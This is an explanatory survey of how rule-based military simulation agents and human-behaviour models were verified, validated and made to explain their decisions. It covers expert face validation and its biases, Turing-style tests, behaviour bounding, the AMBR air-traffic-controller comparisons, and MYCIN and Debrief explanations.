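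These checks depend on translating the agent accurately into a formal model. In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya wanted to find conflicts that arise when rules act together, including after an agent has adapted to a change. His case study did not resolve fundamental differences between the agent's representation and the formal one. If a feature of Soar has no good equivalent in the model, a proof about the model may not hold for the agent.

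Someone also has to say exactly what the agent should do, which is difficult for a job as loosely defined as a pilot's. A summary of Bhattacharyya's project, also called *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, reports that the researchers searched training manuals for requirements for a pilot's behaviour, then used Uppaal to verify how rules worked in combination. It may be easier to concentrate on what the agent must never do, since "never fire without permission" is simpler to write as a formal property than "fly a good intercept". John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, recommended separating such minimum requirements from how well a system performs.

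The other difficulty is size. There appears to be no published proof about a rule base anywhere near as large as TacAir-Soar's. Most early attempts to prove properties of rule-based programs dealt with toy problems, such as noughts and crosses or packing groceries into bags, and even those took a lot of work. The Soar agents that researchers have translated since are research examples with narrow jobs, such as choosing a drone's direction in an enclosed space. *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* takes a similar approach to ACT-R, another cognitive architecture, and includes experiments on whether automatic searches for defects can scale up.

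A paper in Soar's 2025 publication list, by Ganeriwala, Narayan and colleagues including TacAir-Soar developer Randolph Jones, combines formal verification with architecture modelling for an agent that learns. A proof about an agent's original rules may no longer apply after the agent has changed them. However, what Soar learns can take the form of new rules, so an engineer can repeat the translation and checking, which is a different task from verifying a neural network.

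### Whether anyone checked military agents this way

There seems to be no published evidence that anyone used a static checker or model checker on a military simulation agent in service. DARPA paid for a checker intended for military systems, but it never reached them. Lockheed's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991) describes this tool, DEVA, which the company began developing in 1988. Lockheed meant it for programmes such as Pilot's Associate, which was developing an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and for systems to help manage land and naval battles. These were aids for real operations, so even if DEVA had worked on them, that would not have shown that the method worked on simulated pilots.

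DEVA read rules written in KEE, a commercial tool for building expert systems. During development, Lockheed discovered that none of the programmes DEVA was meant for still used KEE rules, and that some had abandoned KEE. The company looked for other users' rule bases but found none, so it tested DEVA on its own examples and on artificial rule bases of about 1,000 rules. With a different translator, DEVA also checked the NASA backpack system, which had 104 rules by Lockheed's count, and found four redundant rules and many that could never fire.

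Checkers did not become common elsewhere either. Boeing had used KB-Reducer on seven of its systems by the mid-1990s, but AT&T, which created it, never put it into operational use. Preece and colleagues say few developers used any such tool, and suggest one reason was the lack of evidence that the tools worked. In a 1991 survey by Daniel O'Leary, developers of business expert systems most often relied on inspection, which usually meant asking an expert to read the knowledge base. Preece considers this arguably the least reliable method.

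Military practice seems to have been similar. Harmon, Hoffman and colleagues (2002), in *Validation of Human Behavior Representations*, reviewed how developers validated simulated people in military models. They found few tools and recommended expert-system checking, which suggests that it was not yet routine. Most developers relied on face validation instead.

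## Could experts tell by watching whether an agent behaved correctly?

In face validation, experts judge an agent by watching it. Simon Goerger, an Army officer who studied the method at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the usual procedure in *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations*. An expert puts the agent in a scenario, gives it orders or changes the situation, and decides whether its response is realistic enough for the intended use. For example, the expert might add a second enemy aircraft when a simulated pilot is halfway through an intercept and see whether the pilot breaks off.

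Petty's *Model Verification and Validation Methods* describes a more systematic validation, of a tool that checks whether a military deployment is feasible. Twenty experienced people assessed the tool in scenarios designed to exercise everything it could do, and gave their verdicts in written questionnaires.

Goerger called face validation the most common way to validate models of human behaviour, largely because the alternatives were poor. An engineer can calculate a missile's path from equations and compare it with a test flight, but no equation predicts when a pilot will commit to an intercept, and there is little data on how people behave in real combat. People also vary, so an agent that turns left where a real pilot once turned right may still be behaving correctly.

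The Pentagon's Defense Modeling and Simulation Office (DMSO) listed four further difficulties in its guide to good practice:

- Even simple human behaviour involves a very large set of possible actions.
- Behaviour does not change in proportion to the situation, as with TacAir-Soar's choice of missile when a target changes course.
- Some agents make random choices, so a tester may be unable to repeat a run.
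- Some agents are so sensitive to their starting conditions that a good result holds only for the scenarios the tester tried.

### What the official guide recommended

DMSO intended validators to do more than watch the agent. Its guide set out seven tasks, and testing the finished agent was the last. Validators were to start by establishing what the simulation required of the agent and collecting a referent, the independent account of real behaviour. They would then check the agent's design and its knowledge base against the requirements and the referent. During each check, they would also pick out the most complex parts so they could concentrate the final tests there.

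Few projects seem to have worked this way. Harmon and colleagues found that few developers wrote down anything like a design that a validator could check, although most tested the results in some form. According to Goerger, organisations routinely left validation until the end and gave it whatever time and money remained. They cut back on experts and runs, and sometimes had to bring in other experts to settle disagreements. The experts were not required to have any training in validation. The organisation paying for the model was normally also responsible for validating it, so it had an interest in a favourable verdict.

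The Army's guidance describes face validation as "a point of departure" for more thorough work. Christopher Lawrence, director of the Dupuy Institute, a military research organisation, wrote in 2019 that the thorough work very rarely followed. He had never seen a report of a face validation, although he had run several validation exercises. This is one analyst's experience, but it fits what Harmon and colleagues found.

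They also describe how, before the Synthetic Theater of War 1997 exercise, validators assessed the behaviours in ModSAF, which generated ground forces as well as aircraft. Early versions had almost no documentation, and nobody had specified how good the behaviours needed to be for the exercise, so the validators could only watch the behaviours and compare them with reality. Since no simulation matches reality completely, one expert could call a behaviour valid and another could call it invalid, with no standard to settle the disagreement.

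One ModSAF behaviour placed tanks in a defensive position. It had a good method for finding cover and places to hide, but if the ground was unsuitable, it spaced the vehicles evenly across the area. It used even spacing 97% of the time, because the terrain database did not support the better method. An officer who saw a row of evenly spaced tanks would have been right that something was wrong, but he might well have blamed the tactics. Rewriting them would not have fixed the fault.

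Experts can also approve of faults. Harmon and colleagues report that experts often described an agent's quirks as distinctly "human" when programming errors had caused them. If a simulated pilot hesitates before firing, an experienced pilot can think of several good reasons for hesitating, even if the real cause is a bug. The experts who watched TacAir-Soar accepted behaviour that fitted a plausible plan, and experts with more experience can think of more such plans.

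RAND's *Criteria for Validating Human Judgments and Developing Behavioral Representation Models* contrasts procedures that yield only "face" validity with measurements that test a theory of what causes a judgement. If the theory is that a pilot breaks off because he is low on fuel, a tester can change only the fuel level and see whether the decision changes. Watching him break off would not show whether low fuel or something else was the cause.

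### How well did the experts agree?

Most of this evidence is anecdotal. Goerger, McGinnis and Darken (2004) tested the experts themselves in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*. They recruited 182 infantry officers who were taking a course at Fort Benning, Georgia. Most were junior captains and senior first lieutenants with experience of urban warfare.

In groups of 20 to 30, the officers watched simulated soldiers carry out two attacks and one defence in a model of the base's urban training site. A program called MANA controlled the soldiers, who appeared on a projected map. The officers rated the soldiers on worksheets adapted from the forms the Army uses to evaluate real infantry squads. The 159 questions covered subtasks first, then whole tasks, whole scenarios and four overall verdicts. Some officers marked each item "go" or "no-go", while others used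 a five-point or seven-point scale. The researchers told some officers that they were watching a live exercise and others that it was a simulation.

Goerger and colleagues looked for four patterns in the answers that they took as signs of bias:

| Bias | What counted as showing it | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Giving no definite answer to a fifth or more of the questions | 23 (13%) |
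| Anchoring | Passing the first task and then over 90% of the rest, although the soldiers did the second task badly, or the same pattern with failing marks | 30 (16%) |
| Confirmation | Giving an overall verdict that did not fit the pattern of the officer's own lower-level marks | 55 (30%) |
| Contrast | Changing partway from lenient to harsh marking, or the reverse | 5 (3%) |

In all, 97 officers (53%) showed at least one of these patterns. The officers' answers were also inconsistent with one another on 50 of the 159 questions (about 31%), even though they had all watched the same behaviour.

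The marking form greatly affected the scores. The researchers converted all the marks to a scale from 0 to 1 and treated an average of about 0.67 or more as a pass. On the first overall question, about the individual soldiers' skills, the groups marking go or no-go averaged 0.82 to 0.92, while the groups using graded scales averaged 0.48 to 0.67, and most of those fell short of a pass. An official deciding whether to accept the simulation could therefore have received opposite answers depending on which form the groups used.

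The different scoring scales probably explain part of this gap. An officer who thought the soldiers were barely adequate would give them a 1 on a go/no-go scale, but perhaps only 0.67 on a graded one. The officers' opinions may therefore have differed less than the averages suggest. But this would not help the official if he saw only an average and a pass mark.

Excluding the 97 officers did not close the gap. Among the remaining 85, the go/no-go groups averaged 0.97 to 1.00 on the same question, and the graded groups averaged 0.54 to 0.78. Agreement with the researchers' answer key improved by about half. But the exclusions also raised all but one of the average scores, changing six from a fail to a pass. This is a problem if the organisation that wants the model approved also chooses which experts to exclude.

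Some of the officers counted as biased may have had good reasons for their answers. One answered only 16 of the 159 questions because he felt the simulation didn't show him enough to judge. He may have been right, since he was watching symbols on a map. Another officer might pass a squad on nearly every subtask but fail it overall because it left a stairway uncovered and would have been killed. His verdict wouldn't match the average of his marks, but many officers would agree with it.

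### What the researchers proposed

Goerger and colleagues suggested training experts with written and visual examples of poor, fair and excellent performance. Practice sessions would help organisers spot people prone to bias and counsel them or, if necessary, remove them. The researchers also recommended adding descriptions to the rating scale, either for its two ends or for every value. For a squad that comes under fire, the lowest rating might mean that the soldiers stay in the open, and the highest might mean that they take cover, return fire and report the enemy's position. Experts would then be less likely to use the same number to mean different things.

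Two other proposals address cases like that of the officer who was worried about the stairway. Experts could give some subtasks more weight than others, so that a fatal mistake counted for more than an untidy formation. A computer could also warn an expert when his overall verdict didn't match his earlier marks, and let him change or explain the verdict. Both seem better than removing people, because they preserve a disagreement that might be important. The paper does not report testing any of these remedies.

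Neither scale was better on every measure. Officers marking go or no-go were more consistent and closer to the key on whole tasks, scenarios and overall verdicts, though it is easier to be consistent with only two possible answers. A graded scale did better on the relationship between subtasks and tasks.

Whether officers thought the scene was live or simulated had no significant effect on how many of them showed bias. Goerger and colleagues concluded that the Army's worksheets are as valid for simulated soldiers as for real ones. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because every officer saw the same computer display. It didn't test whether officers would rate real soldiers the same way. What officers believed about the scene also had a statistically significant effect on how closely their overall verdicts matched the key.

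The study also cannot show whether MANA's soldiers fought well, because it measured accuracy as agreement with the key and did not compare them with real squads performing the same tasks. It covers only one program and one kind of fighting, and the raters were students on a course rather than professional model validators. A small panel of specialists with time to question the developers might do better. Still, the study gives good reason not to accept a panel's verdict without knowing how its members reached it.

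### Would a Turing test work better?

Another approach is to ask experts whether they are watching a person or a program, instead of whether the behaviour is correct. Alan Turing proposed such a test in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Petty, a computer scientist who had written about the idea in 1994, includes a version for simulated forces among his validation methods. If experts can't reliably tell the program's behaviour from a person's, that suggests it is realistic.

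The test has two practical advantages. The experts don't have to agree on what a good attack looks like, and their scores are easy to compare with guessing. An expert who guessed on 20 attacks, half of them led by people, would get about ten right.

Petty describes a trial around 1990 on SIMNET, the early DARPA network of tank simulators. Two platoons of soldiers took turns defending in two scenarios. Their attackers were the other platoon, semi-automated forces, or a mixture of both, which made 12 combinations. The software passed because the defenders could not tell who was attacking them.

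This evidence is weaker than it sounds. As Petty points out, the soldiers had a restricted view from their simulators, and the attackers used only a few tactics, which left little to tell the attackers apart. The soldiers were also busy defending, and some of the tactics they judged may have come from the software's human operator. More generally, the less an observer can see, the easier the test is to pass. An expert who watched a recording from the agent's own position, with nothing else to do, would be harder to fool.

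A more basic objection is that an agent can pass even a demanding test of whether it looks human and still be wrong. A pilot who forgets to identify an aircraft before shooting at it is making a very human mistake. In *Benefits and Consequences of Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems* (2003), Petty distinguishes behaviour that follows the doctrine of the force being simulated from behaviour that is only plausible for a human. Developers usually want both. If a simulated enemy company attacks in a believable way that its real counterpart's doctrine rules out, trainees may learn to defend against an attack they will never face.

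Petty also doubts that much behaviour is implausible for a human, because people in combat sometimes override even the instinct to survive. If so, looking human is a low standard, and an agent that charges a machine gun because of a programming error might meet it.

A Turing test can also fail a useful agent. Observers might identify a simulated company as software because it follows its doctrine more exactly than tired soldiers would, but an instructor could want that for a first lesson. The test could still expose an opponent as easy to recognise as those that trainee pilots exploited in the early 1990s, if the observers had enough time to learn the agent's habits. The test is therefore a reasonable check on whether trainees will treat an agent as a person, but it can't establish that the agent's tactics are correct.

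### How much does validation still depend on experts?

Campbell and Bolton observed in 2005 that there was wide agreement that models of human behaviour needed validating, but much less on what evidence would be enough. The Pentagon's current instruction still doesn't specify this. Researchers have tried to rely less on opinion by automatically comparing agents with people, but experts still make the final judgement in at least one large part of the US military.

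*Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (Hall and Turner, 2025) describes the process used by the office that oversees validation for the Navy's aircraft centre. Its staff may compare a model with test data, another model they already trust, or experts' expectations. Hall and Turner say experts should review the results in all three cases, even when there is plenty of data, because someone has to decide whether a match is close enough for the intended use.

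Hall and Turner's advice on running a review addresses some of the problems that Goerger and colleagues found. They recommend that the organisers write down the intended use and the pass criteria before testing begins. The organisers should also give the experts whatever test data exist, along with an analysis of how the model's results change when its inputs change. A panel should have fewer than eight or ten active members, and the organisers should keep it to the agreed criteria. Otherwise, they warn, the experts start discussing how they would have built the model. The advice is sensible, but it comes from long experience and not from an experiment, and Hall and Turner give no figures for how often two panels would reach the same verdict.

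Their main example is a missile model for a training simulator. The simulated and real missiles took very different paths. Both missed the target, but the predicted miss distance was half the measured one. Some of the test data were wrong too, because the real missile's sensors gave implausible readings early in the flight. To find the source of the error, the analysts fed the real missile's recorded guidance commands into the model. The simulated path was still too low, which suggested that the model's figures for thrust or drag were wrong. Experts reviewing a simulated pilot have no comparable recording of a real pilot's reasoning, so they have to rely much more on their opinion of what a real pilot would have done.

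## Could an agent's behaviour be compared with a person's automatically?

A program can list the differences between recordings of a person and an agent doing the same task, which reduces reliance on experts' opinions. Wallace (2009), in *Behavior Bounding*, explains why this appealed to developers of agents like TacAir-Soar. Normally a developer and an expert both watched the agent in many scenarios. By that stage the developers had already removed the glaring faults, so the two mostly watched correct behaviour.

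The program would work from behaviour traces. An observer can record the situation and the actions for both the person and the agent. An agent can write its goals to a file, but a human pilot has to state his, aloud during the flight or straight afterwards.

### Matching one sequence against another

The simplest method treats each flight as a list of actions or goals. The program finds the expert's list that most resembles the agent's, then counts how many items it would have to insert, delete or replace to make the two identical. It reports each change as a possible error.

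Suppose a pilot identifies a contact, tells his wingman, selects a missile, gains sideways distance and fires. The agent does the same things, but selects the missile before telling the wingman. Two changes turn one list of actions into the other, so the program reports two possible errors, although an instructor probably wouldn't care about the order.

Recording more flights would help, but the number required grows quickly. If a task has two parts and an expert has four acceptable ways of doing each, there are 16 acceptable combinations. The program will raise a false alarm about any combination it hasn't seen.

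An older system, CLIPS-R, let developers specify the order in which an agent could acceptably take actions, for example that it must unlock a door before opening it. Wallace objects that writing such constraints in detail is much like writing the agent's rules, so someone would have to validate the constraints too. CLIPS-R's inventors had tried it only on agents with nine and fifteen rules.

### How behaviour bounding works

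Wallace and Laird (2003) proposed behaviour bounding, a method in which a program works out the constraints from the recordings. It relies on experts explaining fairly well how a task breaks down into goals and subgoals, even if they leave out or misstate the details.

In the intercept example, the program would turn the pilot's first flight into a small tree, with "intercept" at the top and the five steps below it. After one flight, it treats every step as necessary, the order as fixed and any numbers as exact, such as 10 kilometres of sideways distance. Further flights loosen these requirements. If the pilot selects the missile first on his second flight, the program then accepts those two steps in either order. If he also uses a sideways distance of 12 kilometres, it accepts anything from 10 to 12.

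The resulting tree is a strict bound on acceptable behaviour. The program also makes a loose bound by removing every requirement about order, numbers and necessary steps, so that the tree shows only which steps can belong to which goals. It then builds a tree from the agent's flights and compares it with both:

| What the agent does | Within the strict bound? | Within the loose bound? | Verdict |
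|---|---|---|---|
| Selects a missile, tells the wingman, takes 11 km | yes | yes | probably correct |
| Fires before identifying the contact | no | yes | probably wrong |
| Takes 1 km of sideways distance | no | yes | probably wrong |
| Asks the control tower for permission to land as part of the intercept | no | no | wrong |

The third row contains the kind of wrong number that static checkers tend to miss. But the program would also flag 13 kilometres, which the pilot might well have chosen on his next flight.

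The loose bound can exclude almost all possible orders of actions. Take a tree four levels deep in which every goal has two parts, giving 15 goals and 16 actions. If each action happens once, there are 16! possible orders, or about 21 trillion. If the agent must also finish one goal before starting the next, the only choice at each goal is which part comes first. That leaves 2^15, or 32,768 orders, about one in 640 million. But a faulty agent doesn't act at random, so the loose bound won't necessarily catch nearly all real faults.

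Behaviour bounding also needs fewer recordings, because it treats the parts of a task as independent. In the example with two parts and four ways of doing each, four well-chosen recordings are enough, rather than 16. But the tree can't easily express a connection between distant parts of a task. For example, if a pilot needs a different approach after choosing a longer-range missile, the program may still accept either missile with either approach.

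Wallace gives a formula for how many recordings would be enough in the worst case:

m ≥ (1/ε) × [(N² + N) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]

Here N is the number of goals and actions in the tree, ε is the error rate the developer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding that rate. For a tree of 44 goals and actions, a 10% error rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 13,800 recorded flights, more than any project is likely to collect. The formula assumes the worst case, in which any step could constrain any other. The method allows ordering constraints only between steps under the same goal, so the real requirement may be much smaller. The formula is therefore more useful as evidence that the method can handle larger tasks than as a guide to how many flights to record.

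### How well it found planted errors

To test the method, Wallace needed to know exactly which errors were present. He therefore used a correct Soar agent in place of the expert and made faulty copies by randomly changing its knowledge. He then catalogued the errors by hand from the recordings, which was most of the work. Wallace tested behaviour bounding against two versions of sequence matching, one comparing actions and the other comparing goals.

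In the easier task, an agent had to find an object in a grid-like world. Its tree had 32 goals and actions, and each recording contained about 20 to 30 of them. In six of the seven sets of experiments, behaviour bounding found at least as large a share of the errors as either of the two competing methods.

It did badly in the seventh because of a repeated step. The expert sometimes did A, then B, then A again, and sometimes just A then B. Because A had occurred both before and after B, the program dropped any requirement about their order. It then accepted a faulty agent that did B first and then A, which the expert never did. Matching the sequences of goals caught this error easily.

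The other task was urban combat in a simulation built on the video game Unreal. It was developed independently of this research, which makes it a fairer test. Recordings contained between 30 and 200 goals and actions, and the tree had 44 of them. Behaviour bounding failed to detect any errors in two of the six sets of experiments, but this happened more often with the competing methods.

False alarms were also common. On average, behaviour bounding found about one real error for every five differences it reported, excluding the two sets in which it found none. The competing methods reported far more irrelevant differences. Many of the false alarms came from actions an agent takes whenever they are needed, whatever its current goal, such as a simulated pilot answering a radio call. The program treats such an action as part of the goal the agent is pursuing at the time, so the same harmless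 action can appear in different places in the two trees. Ignoring these actions raised the average to about one real error for every three reported differences, but a developer who ignores them will also miss any mistakes in them.

Even a report with many false alarms could save time if it directs a developer to the right place. Wallace tested this with five programmers, each with at least six months' experience with Soar. Each looked for one fault using the report and another using their usual methods. The agent had 78 rules, and each faulty copy differed from the correct one by a single rule. Both faulty copies still found the object, so checking only for success would have missed the faults.

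The programmers found the fault significantly faster with the report (p = 0.0006), but the report made little difference to how long they then took to fix it. This is encouraging, but Wallace chose faults that were likely to favour the method, and the simple task was the one on which it had performed well. None of these experiments compared an agent with a human expert.

### What the comparison could not see

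Behaviour bounding can find only errors that occur in the recordings, and one unusual expert flight can hide an important error even then. Suppose the pilot flies his third intercept alone, so he has no wingman to tell. In the version Wallace tested, the steps under a goal are either all required or all optional, so the program would make all five optional. It would no longer flag an agent that never identified its target. Wallace suggests marking each step separately as "always" or "sometimes", but early results on the urban combat recordings showed only a small improvement.

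The tree also contains little about when or why an agent should act. The early TacAir-Soar agents that committed to intercepts too quickly still performed the right steps in the right order, so behaviour bounding would probably have missed the fault unless someone had recorded the delay before committing.

The method also needs the expert and the agent to use the same names for their goals, arranged in compatible hierarchies. It allows only one chain of goals at a time, from the overall mission down to the current action, and assumes that neither the expert nor the agent learns during the recordings. The method suits Soar agents, whose developers have already named the goals, but would be hard to apply to a learned policy without explicit goals. When the expert is a human pilot, it depends on him describing his goals accurately, either while busy flying or from memory afterwards.

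### Putting people and models in the same situation

Comparisons like these are fair only if the expert and the agent face similar situations. In 1999 Avelino Gonzalez, who co-wrote the survey by Harmon and colleagues, proposed putting an expert and a model in the same simulated situation and comparing their behaviour. A simulator can easily start both from the same position, but keeping their situations the same is harder. If the pilot turns left and the agent turns right, the enemy may respond differently, and a minute later they are in different fights.

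Later differences may then be weak evidence about the agent's judgement. Wallace deals with a related problem by separating the first error in a chain from those it causes, since correcting the first removes the rest. A developer could compare short episodes, or return the agent to the pilot's position after each difference, but would learn less about how well the agent conducts a whole mission.

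Good data on human behaviour were scarce. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a study of how the US military simulated people, found that developers often relied on expert judgement for the numbers in their models. It recommended using published research, experiments and field observation first, and expert judgement only as a last resort. It also advised observing real forces in exercises, because they sometimes depart from doctrine, either through poor training or to surprise an enemy. Records of such exercises would have provided an independent check on Kleiner and Carey's simulated commanders, whose knowledge and tests both came from doctrine.

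The Council described three ways to validate a model. Grounding means showing that its simplifications are reasonable. Calibration means adjusting it until its results fit real data. Statistical comparison means testing its predictions against data from comparable conditions. Few models of individual combatants or units had been tested by statistical comparison, and many had only been grounded. The Council recommended involving investigators who had not built the model, and suggested a review board to make sure developers followed standard procedures. It also suggested comparing each new version with the old one to check that the model still behaved correctly. But it acknowledged that validation could take a team several years, and that adequately demonstrating some models' validity might be impossible.

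### Four models of an air traffic controller

The Air Force Research Laboratory then paid for an unusually direct comparison of models and people, the Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project. *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (Gluck, Pew and Young, 2005) describes how four teams used different cognitive architectures to model the same tasks. BBN Technologies designed the experiments and collected data from people doing the tasks. Earlier researchers had often compared a model with human data, but each team usually chose its own task, which made it difficult to compare the models with one another.

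In the first experiment, people and models acted as air traffic controllers in a simplified simulation. They accepted incoming aircraft, handed over departing ones and answered requests to fly faster. They received 50 penalty points each time their slowness made an aircraft wait, and 10 for each incorrect message. In one version of the task, colours showed which aircraft needed attention. In the other, controllers had to work this out from lists of messages.

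*The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) reports that all four models approximated the trends and typical values in the human data. One team's report gives details that this summary leaves out. *Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints* (Rosbe, Chong and Kieras, 2001) describes a model that combined Soar with EPIC, an architecture that simulates the limits of human eyes and hands. The model ran so slowly that the team could do only one run per condition. On the scenarios supplied for developing the model, its scores generally fell within the range of people's scores, but it didn't reproduce their average or variation. Without the colours, even its best score was much worse than the best human score.

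The model also had to rate its own workload, as the human participants did. It sometimes reported a low workload when it had performed badly. Rosbe and colleagues weren't sure whether this was a bug, but were inclined to think it was realistic, because people's ratings don't always match their performance either. They may have been right, but experts watching simulated soldiers had excused programming errors as human quirks in much the same way. Even with numerical data, researchers still had to interpret the results.

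In the second experiment, the controllers also had to learn when to allow an aircraft to change altitude. Gluck and Pew's *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* reports that the right answer depended on the aircraft's fuel, its size and the turbulence. In some problems one of these properties determined the answer, in others there were exceptions, and in the hardest there was no simple rule. The experiment tested each kind of problem at three levels of workload, with ten people in each of the nine conditions. Participants completed eight ten-minute scenarios.

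The teams received the human learning data while they were building their models, so the organisers expected a fairly good fit. The organisers withheld the data from a further test, in which people judged aircraft with values they had not seen before and received no feedback, and the models had to predict those judgements. In *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, Campbell and Bolton (2005) compare the models' fit to the learning data with their predictions of the new judgements to show how much harder prediction was, but they give no figures for the difference. Both had supervised some of the data collection, and they consider this kind of test much stronger evidence than a good fit to data the developers have already seen.

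These comparisons depended on a task with a limited set of actions and clear penalties. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) argues that automatic testing is not enough for real air traffic control, because good practice is too difficult to turn into numerical measures. The paper instead adapts the basic course for human controllers into a framework in which people help assess AI agents.

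### How close is close enough?

Seven years after the Council's advice, Campbell and Bolton wrote that developers still rarely did validation well. They thought expert opinion was useful for finding faults and winning users' support, but not enough to validate a model. Comparing a model with human data could provide better evidence if developers chose the right statistics.

A common mistake was to run a test designed to detect a difference and, when it found none, conclude that the model matched people. With only a few runs, such a test can easily miss a large difference. Campbell and Bolton recommend measuring how closely the model's results match people's, and assessing trends separately from exact values. Suppose a simulated pilot responds to changes in range exactly as real pilots do, but always fires ten seconds later. The model matches the trend but gets every firing time wrong. That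 may be enough to tell which of two situations makes pilots fire sooner, but not to predict whether a particular missile will hit.

A close match can also be misleading if developers have overfitted the model, meaning they have adjusted it to fit accidental features of the data. The usual check is to build the model with some of the data and test it on the rest. Mathematicians can also give less credit to a model that is flexible enough to fit almost anything, but Campbell and Bolton note that these methods don't extend easily to rule-based agents. A developer who adds a special rule every time an agent differs from a recording could overfit by hand, making the agent match the recorded flights more closely but not necessarily new ones.

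Campbell and Bolton also question whether a model used for training needs to reason as people do. In an earlier study, they and a colleague built three models of the same experts' performance, each with a different reasoning strategy, and used them to give trainees feedback. At most one of the strategies could have matched the experts' own, but feedback based on any of the models significantly improved trainees' performance. Campbell and Bolton therefore suggest judging a training model mainly by whether it helps people learn.

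Judging an agent by how much its trainees improve fits the official emphasis on intended use, and training organisations often collect the necessary scores anyway. But if the agent is a simulated opponent, trainees can get better at beating it just by exploiting its weaknesses. A more convincing test would have pilots practise against the agent and then measure how well they fought other people.

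## How did agents explain their decisions, and did the explanations help?

A recording shows what a simulated pilot did, but an officer at a debriefing also wants to know why. Developers of simulation agents took much of their approach to explaining decisions from medicine, particularly from MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s. MYCIN used rules to work out which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give.

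MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the developers' own history, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule MYCIN was using. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would give a doctor a partial justification. MYCIN's rules were combinations of 60 standard components, so the programmers wrote an English template for each component and the computer assembled the sentences.

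*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how a doctor could use MYCIN's explanations. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed "WHY", it displayed the rule that needed the answer. MYCIN had already established three facts about the organism, and if the infection had also started outside the hospital, the rule would conclude that the organism probably belonged to a particular family of bacteria. Typing "WHY" again showed how MYCIN would use that conclusion. Typing "HOW" showed whether a fact had come from another rule or from the doctor's answer to an earlier question.

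Doctors needed programs to explain their advice because the doctors remained morally and legally responsible for the treatment. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 requirements for such programs on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain advice rated highest, averaging 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, perhaps because a doctor who can follow the reasoning might catch the mistake. The physicians may not have been typical, since 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and the rest had connections with Stanford.

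In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) describes an important gap in MYCIN's explanations, which he found while trying to teach medical students with its rules. Rule 543 treated a patient's use of steroids as evidence that *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria was causing bacterial meningitis. MYCIN could display this rule, but the rule didn't include the reason steroids would make those bacteria more likely. The rule's author knew the reason but didn't need to write it down for the program to work. Some of MYCIN's choices had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535.

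### How Debrief found the reasons for a decision

Printing rules would have worked even less well for TacAir-Soar, which fired over 6,000 of them in a typical run. In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) argues that such explanations contain too much programming detail and too little about the subject. Johnson, who worked at USC's Information Sciences Institute, wrote an addition to TacAir-Soar called Debrief. It worked out which features of the situation had made the difference to a decision, instead of listing the rules behind it.

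To do this, Debrief needed a record of what the agent had believed at each important moment. A developer first marked the operators that Debrief should be able to explain and described the relevant parts of working memory. Whenever the agent applied a marked operator during a flight, Debrief stored that event and all changes to working memory since the last stored event. It used Soar's built-in learning mechanism to store these memories as new rules, typically several hundred per run. Afterwards, it could rebuild the agent's working memory at any stored event.

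In Johnson's example, the agent is on patrol when its radar detects an unknown aircraft. A radar plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the agent intercepts it, destroys it with a missile and goes back to its patrol. Debrief then displays a summary of the mission. The user selects the statement "I started using my weapons" and asks for the reason. Debrief finds it as follows:

1. It rebuilds working memory as it was at that moment, when the agent had decided to intercept and had just chosen its path.
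2. It runs the agent's own intercept rules on a copy of that memory, disconnected from the simulator so that nothing flies or fires. The agent again chooses to use its weapons, which confirms that the copy is good enough to explain the decision.
3. It removes one feature of the situation and runs the rules again. If the agent now chooses a different action, that feature mattered.
4. If the feature has parts, Debrief tests those too. The enemy aircraft, for example, is one item in working memory, with several facts attached to it.

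In this case Debrief needed seven reruns, each with something removed or changed. Two established that the enemy aircraft mattered, and the other five showed which facts about it mattered. The agent had contact with the aircraft, had identified it as hostile and as the main threat, had satisfied the rules of engagement and had chosen a path for the intercept. Debrief put these findings into a sentence and added that, in a slightly different situation, the agent might have flown towards the enemy to close the distance.

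The user could then ask why the agent believed it had satisfied the rules of engagement. Debrief answered that the aircraft was hostile, that the agent had identified it electronically and that the radar plane had confirmed the identification. Johnson added questions about beliefs after trying Debrief with Naval Reserve fighter pilots, who kept wanting to challenge statements in its explanations.

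Debrief needed only seven reruns, despite the agent's many inputs, because Soar learned a general rule from each one. The rule covered every situation in which the same facts led to the same choice, so if Debrief then removed something irrelevant, the rule fired immediately and no rerun was necessary. The rules also applied to later questions, so explanations became faster during a session.

The method could miss reasons that depended on something being absent, such as the requirement that no other intercept was under way, because Soar's learning mechanism could not always trace a decision back to such conditions. Developers could avoid this by recording absences explicitly, for example with the value "unknown". Debrief could also save working memory slightly too late, after an operator had already changed it. It then searched for a mixture of the memories from before and after the decision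 that would make the agent choose the same action, so the situation it explained might never have existed in that exact form.

Removing features one at a time has another weakness. Suppose a pilot breaks off an attack if it is low on fuel or out of missiles, and on this flight it is both. If Debrief removes the fuel shortage, the pilot still breaks off for lack of missiles. If it removes the missile shortage instead, the pilot still breaks off for lack of fuel. Debrief could therefore report that neither mattered. Removing a feature also can't show how much it would have to change to alter the decision. An officer might learn that the agent fired because of the enemy's range, but not at what range it would have waited.

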